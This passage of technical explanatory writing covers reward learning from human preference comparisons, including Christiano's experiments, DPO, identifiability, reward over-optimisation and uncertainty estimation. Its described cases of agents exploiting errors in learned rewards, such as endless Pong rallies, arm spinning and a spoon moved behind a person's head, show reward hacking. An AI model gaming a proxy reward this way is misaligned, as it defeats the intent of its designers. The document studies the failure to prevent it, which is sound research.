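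Finally, they shifted and scaled each network's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, then averaged the three. Without the scaling, a network whose rewards had grown large would dominate the average. The standard deviation was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also settled on 0.05, by trial and error. They report that the value matters for stable training because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

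Setting the mean of the fitted reward to zero is arbitrary, and it could do harm if the agent could end a run early. Christiano and colleagues had already removed that possibility, but they did so because it could reveal something about the goal without any human answer. In the standard versions of these tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over or the player dies. They replaced this signal with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

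The contractors who answered the queries received a short guide to each task. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got into the situation. For a hopping robot, they were to judge first by movement to the right and use height to break ties. The experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words, and they provide less evidence about goals that the experts themselves find hard to state.

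### What 700 and 5,500 comparisons achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, including running, swimming and balancing a pole, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as a synthetic oracle's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers were clearly more useful than the oracle's, apparently because people were instructed to favour the robot standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

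With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the fitting spreads credit over whole clips. If a robot usually leans forward before it moves fast, leaning forward earns some reward too, and the agent gets a useful signal earlier. In the published version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues also mention less interesting explanations, such as a change in the relative scale of the rewards.

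Atari was harder. The human experiments used 5,500 comparisons per game. With synthetic answers, the agent matched or came close to one trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Q\*bert it eventually came near that performance but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached it, although it often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Human answers mostly did as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. The exceptions were Enduro, where human answers did better, and Q\*bert, where they failed.

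These human results come from one run per task, while the synthetic curves average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short. The overall pattern is convincing, but it is uncertain exactly how many synthetic answers one human answer is worth.

Christiano and colleagues then taught agents behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes of scenery confused it. The researchers answered the queries themselves. They had no true reward to measure the results against, so the evidence consists of videos.

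"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that five hours of human answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs are so close, the paper sees diminishing returns in reducing the number of answers much further.

### Why fitting and acting must alternate

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the answers at the start, about the behaviour of an untrained agent. This produced the endless Pong rallies. The agent had about 5,000 synthetic answers, nearly as many as in the normal procedure, so a shortage of answers did not cause the problem.

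An untrained Pong player misses the ball most of the time and seldom scores, so the main difference between the two clips in most pairs is probably whether the agent lost a point. A function fitted to these pairs can predict nearly all of the judgements well by giving a low reward to a missed ball, even though the data contain almost no examples of winning a point. The agent then becomes good at returning the ball, and its games stop resembling anything in the data. An endless rally avoids every event the function penalises. Christiano and colleagues describe this as capturing only part of the true reward, and found that maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

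A low loss on held-out answers would not have revealed the problem, because those answers came from the same beginner's games. New answers about the new behaviour do help. If the expert compares a rally with a clip in which the agent scores, that one answer provides information that thousands of early ones could not. The normal procedure therefore collected only a quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the Atari comparisons before training. It collected the rest at a falling rate, which on the robots halved after two million frames. On Atari, the reward function was trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers did not outweigh new ones.

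Kaufmann and colleagues cite later studies that support this. In one, optimizing a policy too far against a reward function fitted beforehand worsened its true performance. Another found that a reward function fitted alongside one policy may not work for a new policy trained from scratch. Presumably the new policy makes mistakes that the first one never made, so no expert has judged them.

Alternation is limited because the expert can only compare what the agent does. In the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. They had it imitate recorded human games before the loop began, and in some experiments they also generated comparisons automatically by assuming that a clip from a human game is better than one from the agent's first attempts.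 With demonstrations, the agent typically needed about half as much human time to reach the same performance. In Private Eye, however, it did considerably worse with comparisons than with imitation alone, unless the automatic comparisons were included.

### Relabelling old experience

Because the reward function keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from the latest behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms need a lot of new experience. Other algorithms store past experience in a buffer and reuse it, but each stored step keeps the reward predicted at the time. After a few refits, the buffer contains rewards from several outdated functions.

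*PEBBLE* solves this by recomputing the reward of every stored step after each refit. This takes only computing time, since the states and actions stay the same. Lee and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss unchanged. An untrained robot just twitches, so its first clips are hard to judge. They therefore have the agent practise before the first query with a substitute reward, which is higher the further a state lies from its nearest neighbours among the states already visited. This teaches the agent to move in varied ways, so the expert has varied movements to compare.

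On three walking and running tasks, this agent, given 1,400 synthetic answers, performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 answers, performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved performance a lot, and the practice phase improved it further. The synthetic oracle never made a mistake, so these results are optimistic for human experts.

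Lee and colleagues also answered some queries themselves, and taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 answers. The 2017 system had used 900. These were separate demonstrations with no common measure of quality, so the ratio is only a rough sign of progress. In another of their examples, a two-legged robot trained on the standard hand-written reward achieved top scores while walking on one leg, but walked on both after 200 human answers.

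### Language models, with and without a separate reward function

Reward models for language models use the same loss. Developers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues describe this new layer as a weighted sum of features, like the function for the car, except that the features are the model's internal representation of the request and reply. One common model with seven billion parameters has 4,096 of these features. Training adjusts the rest of the network along with the new layer, so the features change too.

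The number scores the reply as a whole, which removes the need to divide credit between words while fitting the reward. The division then falls to the reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has to work out which words earned the score. To keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model before this stage. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the policy maximises

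$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities lie apart and $\beta$ sets the price of the distance.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward function and the reinforcement learning. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

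$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over all possible replies. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

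The last term is the same for every reply to a given request. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. The missing zero, a nuisance for the car, is what makes the method possible. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the predicted gap is now

$$d = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

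and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts it into the familiar loss $-\log \sigma(d)$ and adjusts the policy itself. Say that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training has so far doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.139$, and the policy implies a 53.5% chance that the expert prefers the first reply. The push on the gap is still 0.465, so training moves the probabilities further apart. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters. A simpler version that raised one probability and lowered the other without it could make the language model degenerate.

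They tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence on dialogue is weaker, because the PPO model available for the comparison was no better than the untuned model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

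In its basic form, DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, the arrangement that failed in Pong. But DPO penalises the language model for moving away from the reference policy, which keeps its replies near the kind that the experts judged. The Pong player had no such penalty for moving away from its early games. The protection is only partial, because the policy has to move away from the reference policy to improve. DPO also gives up an advantage of a separate reward function, which can score new replies to requests that no expert has judged and so provide further training. In the summarising experiment, PPO had such extra requests and DPO did not, yet DPO also did better on news articles, which neither had trained on. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence. They left open whether DPO over-optimises as reward models do, and suspected that a slight decline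 late in the dialogue training might be an instance of it.

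## What counts as an exact fit

While an algorithm fits a reward function, it can only check how well the function predicts the expert's answers. The designer wants something else, namely an agent that behaves as the expert wishes. A fitted function can therefore be exact in three different senses:

- It *fits the answers* if it predicts every judgement collected so far.
- It *recovers the reward* if it equals the true reward function, apart from changes that no answer could reveal.
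- It *yields the best policy* if the policy that maximises it is also best under the true reward. The agent's regret, which is the true return it loses by following the learned policy instead of the best one, is then zero.

### A perfect score and the wrong policy

In the earlier car example, three comparisons showed that the penalty for a second of tailgating is equivalent to between 10 and 20 metres of progress. Suppose the true penalty is 19 metres and the fitted function puts it at 11. The function still predicts all three answers. But if the car can gain 15 metres by tailgating for one second, it will tailgate, because the fitted function counts this as a net gain of 4 metres, although it is a net loss of 4 under the true reward. The function fits the answers, but it neither recovers the true reward nor yields the best policy.

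With a fitted penalty of 17 metres, the function would still be wrong, but the car would correctly turn down the 15-metre gain. It would choose wrongly only if it could gain between 17 and 19 metres. A fitted function can therefore yield the best policy without recovering the true reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that an algorithm wastes questions if it tries to determine every parameter exactly, because many parameter values lead to the same behaviour.

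Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. A fitted function $\hat r$ has the same best policies as the true reward if and only if one can assign a number $\Psi(s)$ to every state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

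for every action $a$, with equality for the truly best actions and no others. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\Psi(s)$ is the highest return the agent can still get from state $s$ under the fitted function. The best actions have to reach it exactly, while every other action may have any reward that keeps it below. If the car can always brake in time, a collision can cost 600 points or six million without changing the best policy.

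This freedom shrinks when training fails to produce the best policy, as is usually the case. Skalse and colleagues note that it may then be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, including the mediocre ones.

### What the answers leave open

Whether a recovered reward function yields the best policy depends on which changes to the function would leave the human answers the same.

The simplest such change is adding a constant to the reward for every step. It can't be detected by comparing clips of equal length, but it matters when runs vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. If the fitted function adds two points to every step, the agent gains a point per step and does best by never arriving. In the paper's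 experiments with tasks of this kind, the usual fitting method performed catastrophically badly without a workaround, with both human and synthetic answers.

Reward can also move from one step to another. Say the true function pays the car 100 points on arrival, while the fitted one pays 60 for crossing a bridge on the way and 40 on arrival. The fitted function also takes the 60 points back if the car recrosses the bridge or the drive ends early. Researchers call such a change potential shaping, and its general form is

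$$\hat r(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, here 60 beyond the bridge and 0 before it and at the end of the drive. Without discounting, the potentials cancel over a complete drive except for the first and last, which are both zero here. Every complete drive therefore has the same return under both reward functions, so comparing complete drives cannot distinguish them. Potential shaping never changes the best policy, a result from 1999 that Skalse and colleagues extend. Comparing short clips can reveal the shaping, because a clip that ends just after the bridge earns 60 points under one function and none under the other.

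A third gap is that error-free comparisons don't show how much better one clip is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble, adapted here to the car. Staying behind a lorry earns 0 points. Overtaking succeeds half the time, earning 11 points, and otherwise loses 10. Its expected return is 0.5, so the car should overtake. If a fitted function gives success 9 points instead of 11, the expected return becomes −0.5 and the car stays behind. Yet both functions predict the same answers from an expert who never makes a mistake, because success still beats staying behind and staying behind still beats failure. No number of such comparisons could distinguish the two functions, so the fitted one matches them all even though its best policy is wrong.

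### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Oddly, an expert who makes mistakes can provide the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in return grows, so the share of mistakes on a repeated question reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove what an algorithm could learn from unlimited answers of each kind:

| Answers | What they leave open | Enough to find a best policy? |
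|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of steps that cannot occur | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Also potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Also the scale of the reward and, in some environments, the relative size of gaps | Not always |

The first row includes comparisons between a single step and an empty clip. The empty clip's return is zero, so these comparisons identify the constant. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't identify it, whether or not the expert makes mistakes.

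All three rows assume that the agent stays in the environment where the expert judged it. In a simulator without ice, for example, the reward for driving on ice can be anything. Skalse and colleagues note that if the designer moves the car to an environment with very different states, the fitted reward there depends mostly on whatever assumptions the learning algorithm makes.

Learning the size of a gap from mistakes can also take a great many answers. With a gap of 11, the expert errs about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 9, about once in 8,100. A noisier expert, for whom the same gaps count as 1.1 and 0.9, would prefer the successful overtaking 75.0% and 71.1% of the time, respectively. An algorithm would need about 500 answers to this one question to separate the two rates by two standard errors. If the reward function has few parameters, the algorithm can pool answers from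 different pairs and so needs fewer for each pair.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the method also depends on the right response model. Suppose the expert answers at random 10% of the time, but the algorithm uses the plain Bradley-Terry model. It infers gaps from the share of mistakes, so it estimates a true gap of 10 as 2.9 and a true gap of 3 as 2.3. If an overtaking manoeuvre gains 10 points with a probability of one quarter and loses 3 otherwise, its true expected return is 0.25. The fitted function puts it at about −1, so the car again stays behind when it should overtake.

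Knox and colleagues question a more basic assumption of the model, that people judge a clip by the rewards collected in it. In one of their examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car would hit a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second clip. They therefore propose a model in which people judge a clip by how much expected return its decisions lose compared with the best possible decisions. Under this model, unlimited answers about every possible pair of clips are enough to find a best policy, even if the answers are error-free and the clips are equally long. The model also predicted the judgements of people recruited online better than the usual model did, and led to better policies. However, it assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, and the algorithm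 has to estimate the best achievable return for each reward function it considers.

### Low prediction error, high regret

A real expert gives a limited number of answers, and only about the behaviour that somebody collected. The loss averages the reward function's errors over that behaviour. The agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and it may find behaviour whose reward the function greatly overestimates.

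A fitted reward function can predict almost every comparison correctly and still lead to high regret. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 collected drives stay on the road, with true returns of up to 10, and the function predicts each of these returns exactly. In the remaining drive, the car takes a short cut along the pavement. Its true return is −50, but the function predicts 20. The average error is 70/10,000, or 0.007 points. If a tester draws pairs at random, only about one in 5,000 includes the pavement drive, so the function predicts 99.98% of the comparisons correctly. But an agent trained on this function learns to drive on the pavement every time, and its regret is 10 − (−50) = 60.

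A low error can still guarantee something if the data cover every possible behaviour. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error, and suppose every drive the agent could choose makes up at least a share $p$ of the data. Let $b$ be the truly best drive and $c$ the one the agent chooses because $\hat G(c) \ge \hat G(b)$. Then

$$G(b) - G(c) \;\le\; \big|G(b) - \hat G(b)\big| + \big|\hat G(c) - G(c)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

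The last step holds because the two errors, each weighted by at least $p$, cannot add up to more than $\varepsilon$. In the example, the limit is 0.007/0.0001 = 70, close to the actual regret of 60. The limit goes to zero as the error does. But a drive of a few hundred steps can go in more ways than anyone could record, so most possible drives are missing from the data. For those drives $p$ is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

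The direction of an error matters more than its size. If the function predicted −500 for the pavement drive instead of 20, the average error would be more than six times as large, at 0.045, but the car would stay on the road and the regret would be zero.

### Functions that predict well and train badly

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure in simulated robots. They took a well-trained policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality. A synthetic oracle compared all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a neural network to these comparisons, tested it on new trajectories, and trained agents on its predictions.

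| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the fitted reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the fitted function gave the failing agent a higher return than the successful one. The agent failed because it did what the function rewarded, not because of a fault in the reinforcement learning algorithm.

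Tien and colleagues traced the failures to features that happened to correlate with success in the data. In the reaching task, joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the learned function gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions on the recorded trajectories, none of which had extreme speeds. But the agent folded its arm and spun it so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else. In the feeding task, the recorded robots nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the function learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A signed difference can fall below zero, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

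Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching agent but did not help the feeding agent, whose reward function was wrong about a relevant feature. More data did not reliably help. As the number of comparisons for the reaching task rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13 to −43.

Accuracy on new comparisons gave little warning of a bad policy. Some reward functions fitted to noisy answers predicted new comparisons at least as well as those fitted to perfect answers, but produced far worse policies. Tien and colleagues also compared two network sizes using EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores differences such as potential shaping. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour of agents trained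 with the learned functions (0.707 against 0.598).

The exception was a task with a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. There, the function fitted to the most data correctly ranked the better policy higher. Its agent still performed badly, but probably because of the reinforcement learning rather than the fitted function. All the tasks were small simulations, and Tien and colleagues chose the main three because they showed the problem, so the results establish that it can happen but not how often.

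### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimisation in language models. They used a large reward model as the synthetic oracle to label 100,000 comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and scored the results with the oracle. As optimisation increased, the predicted reward kept rising, but the oracle's reward rose at first and later fell, an effect known as over-optimisation.

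Gao and colleagues tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, these formulas described the oracle's reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

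The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where optimisation has produced no net gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error explains only part of the effect. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better on average, because selecting high scores partly selects noise that happens to be high. But a higher score still means a better reply on average in this model, so the true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different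 form or that something else is also at work. Features like those in Tien's experiments are one possible explanation.

More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation, although fewer than about 2,000 hardly improved on chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, turn this dependence into a formula. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. Let $K$ be the permitted divergence, and $m$ the number of comparisons multiplied by the share of all replies that suit a given request. Whatever the method, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

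$$\sigma_R \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2m)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $m$ comparisons involve at most $2m$ replies, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations with $m = 1{,}000$ and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as many comparisons raise it by only 38%.

The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, since a judgement on one reply normally reveals something about similar ones. The square root of the logarithm still explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters answered the comparisons in place of human experts, as a model did in Gao's experiments.

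Developers choosing a reward model need to know whether its accuracy on a standard test predicts how good the resulting policy will be. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls a mismatch between the two the "proxy gap". *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its own accuracy scores strongly predicted results for best-of-$n$ sampling, but that for reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared these scores with the results of reinforcement learning and found that accuracy correlated negatively with improvement. Accuracy on requests from the policy's own training data was a much better predictor. Both findings fit the argument about averages, because an accuracy score is informative about a policy only if the test resembles what that policy will encounter and produce.

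### How to keep the errors from mattering

The pavement example assumed that the expert stops answering once training starts. As in Pong, fresh answers about the agent's new behaviour can correct the reward function, but only if the comparison includes an ordinary drive. If the agent now drives only on the pavement and both clips come from its latest behaviour, the expert can only say which pavement drive is better.

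Tien and colleagues found that collecting new answers did not fix their agents' poor performance. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten new trajectories from the current policy, had the oracle compare them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward function and the policy. The function's accuracy stayed high throughout. They describe this test as preliminary, and its result is hard to reconcile with the successes of Christiano and colleagues. One possible explanation is that each round continued from a function and a policy that had already gone wrong.

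Another remedy limits the policy's divergence from a reference policy. If the reference policy takes the pavement in one drive out of 10,000, a policy that always does so has a divergence of $\log 10{,}000 = 9.2$, so any lower limit rules it out. But even a limit of 1 lets the share of pavement drives rise from 0.01% to about 16%. The limit reduces the harm without removing the agent's incentive. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on the divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not give a higher true reward for the same divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest raising the limit in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

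Keeping a robot's behaviour close to its initial behaviour is no use when it starts with random movements, so Tien and colleagues penalised distance from the recorded trajectories instead. They trained a second network to distinguish recorded from new behaviour, used it to estimate how far the two diverged, and subtracted that estimate from the reward. The agent apparently learned to exploit errors in this network too, and performed even worse.

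The most general reply is that most errors do not matter. The condition of Skalse and colleagues implies that the reward function can be very wrong about bad behaviour as long as it ranks that behaviour below the best, and that only the differences among good policies need to be accurate. An algorithm therefore needs fewer answers, and some methods choose their queries accordingly. But the pavement drive was a bad policy that looked like a good one, so the algorithm had no basis for ignoring it.

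One way to deal with such cases is to use a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the predicted reward wherever the answers leave it uncertain. The algorithm must first measure that uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features. It shows that a policy trained on the most probable reward function can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

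## How reward uncertainty is represented and measured

An algorithm must identify which rewards are uncertain before it can lower its estimates of them or query the expert about them. A single fitted reward function does not provide this information. It may predict a 50% chance that the expert prefers one clip to another because the expert would be torn between them, or because none of the answers so far were relevant to how the clips differ.

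### Answers that are unpredictable but teach nothing

When experts find two clips equally good, they pick one more or less at random, and no amount of data will make that answer predictable. This noise in the answers is called *aleatoric uncertainty*. *Epistemic uncertainty* arises when the expert has a preference that the algorithm hasn't yet learned, so more judgements will reduce it.

Suppose the answers so far leave two equally likely reward functions for the car, one strict about tailgating and the other lenient. Pair 1 consists of two nearly identical clips of quiet driving, and both functions give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. Pair 2 consists of a fast clip with tailgating and a slow clip without it. The lenient function gives the fast clip a 90% chance, and the strict one gives it 10%.

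The average of the two functions' predictions is 50% for both pairs, so both answers are equally hard to predict. But the answer to pair 1 doesn't change how likely each function is, while the answer to pair 2 makes one of them nine times as likely as the other.

Entropy measures this in bits. A yes-or-no answer with probability $p$ has the entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 90%. Both pairs start with 1 bit of unpredictability. If the algorithm knew which function was right, pair 1 would still have 1 bit, but pair 2 would have only 0.47. The difference of 0.53 bits is the *mutual information* between the answer $y$ to query $Q$ and the reward parameters $\theta$:

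$$I(y;\theta \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta, Q)\big].$$

The mutual information can also be calculated from how much an answer reduces the algorithm's uncertainty about which reward function is right. That uncertainty is 1 bit before the answer to pair 2 and 0.47 bits afterwards, when the odds are 90 to 10. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate the mutual information by sampling plausible reward functions and subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction.

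Many systems instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities, which is simpler to compute. The total variance of an answer, like its entropy, splits into disagreement between the functions and noise (*RewardUQ*, 2026). For pair 2 the total is 0.25, with 0.16 from disagreement and 0.09 from noise. Two further pairs show where the measures differ.

| Pair | Predictions of the two functions | Variance between them | Mutual information (bits) |
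|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.14 |

Pair 3 ranks above pair 4 by variance but below it by mutual information. Both reward functions favour the same clip in pair 4, but the first gives the other clip a 1% chance of being picked and the second gives it 30%. If the expert picks that other clip, the first function is almost ruled out. Pair 4's higher mutual information depends on the response model. If the model allows for 10% random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, the mutual information falls to 0.10 bits for pair 3 and 0.09 for pair 4, so pair 3 ranks higher on both measures.

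An algorithm that looked only for predictions near 50% could not distinguish pair 1 from pair 2. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, encountered this problem with human comparisons of text summaries. The noise varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

### Weights and Gaussian processes

Both measures require a set of plausible reward functions, with a probability for each. When the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities directly. Suppose ten metres of progress are worth one point, and the penalty for a second of tailgating is equally likely to be worth 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 metres. The expert then prefers 30 metres without tailgating to 40 metres with one second of it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this answer has a probability of 0.38 if the penalty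 is 5 metres and 0.82 if it is 25. The algorithm multiplies each penalty's starting probability by the probability of the answer under that penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. The probability of the 5-metre penalty falls from 20% to 12%, and that of the 25-metre penalty rises from 20% to 27%.

The posterior is the probability distribution over the reward function's weights, given the expert's answers. Listing the probability of every combination of weights quickly becomes impossible, since ten values for each of ten weights already make ten billion combinations. Programs therefore draw samples from the posterior, which is practical only for reward functions with few parameters. The method also cannot represent uncertainty about a feature that nobody listed. If the expert dislikes harsh braking and no feature records it, further answers still narrow the posterior, but around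 weights that penalize whatever happens to accompany harsh braking.

A Gaussian process models reward without a list of weights, by treating the rewards of any set of states as jointly normally distributed. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the rewards of two states, usually based on how close together the states are. A judgement about one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states. Far from all judged states, the standard deviation returns to its starting value, as pessimistic algorithms require. Daniel and colleagues used this representation for their grasping robot.

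A Gaussian process uses a matrix that grows with every query. Its main computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of queries, so twice as many queries take eight times as long. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, tested one on a standard optimisation problem, finding the lowest point of a narrow curved valley, using only comparisons. With two input variables, it processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours. With ten variables, it ran out of memory after 650, while a neural network completed all 4,000. These limits are specific to one program on one machine. However, in a space with many dimensions, nearly every state is far from every other, so a judgement about one state gives little information about the others, and more computing power would not solve this.

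### Ensembles

Deep networks have too many parameters for either method, and the most common substitute is an ensemble of $K$ networks that differ in their random starting points and often in their resamples of the answers. The algorithm uses their average $\bar r$ as the reward and their standard deviation $u$ as the uncertainty:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

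A pessimistic estimate is then $\bar r - \beta u$, with a multiplier $\beta$ that the designer chooses.

Training $K$ large networks takes $K$ times as much computation as training one, so developers of language models share most of the computation between the $K$ reward predictors. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a frozen language model turns each request and reply into a list of numbers, and several small networks, called heads, each compute a reward from that list. Only the heads need training. Training a single network and leaving dropout on while it makes predictions takes even less computation, and each prediction then comes from a slightly different version of the network.

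Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward, which is a problem for measuring uncertainty too. If one head gives two replies rewards of 1 and 3 and another gives them 101 and 103, both heads predict the same difference between the replies, but the standard deviation of each reply's reward across the heads is about 71. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by shifting every network's output to a mean of zero. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the rewards centred on zero, and describes this step as crucial but often overlooked.

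### The Laplace approximation

An algorithm can also estimate uncertainty from a single trained network, instead of several, by estimating how much its parameters could change before the fit got noticeably worse. The Laplace approximation does this using the curvature of the loss at its minimum. The human judgements determine the parameters well in directions where the loss rises steeply, but poorly where it is nearly flat. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in all directions, and its inverse serves as the covariance matrix of a normal distribution centred on the fitted parameters.

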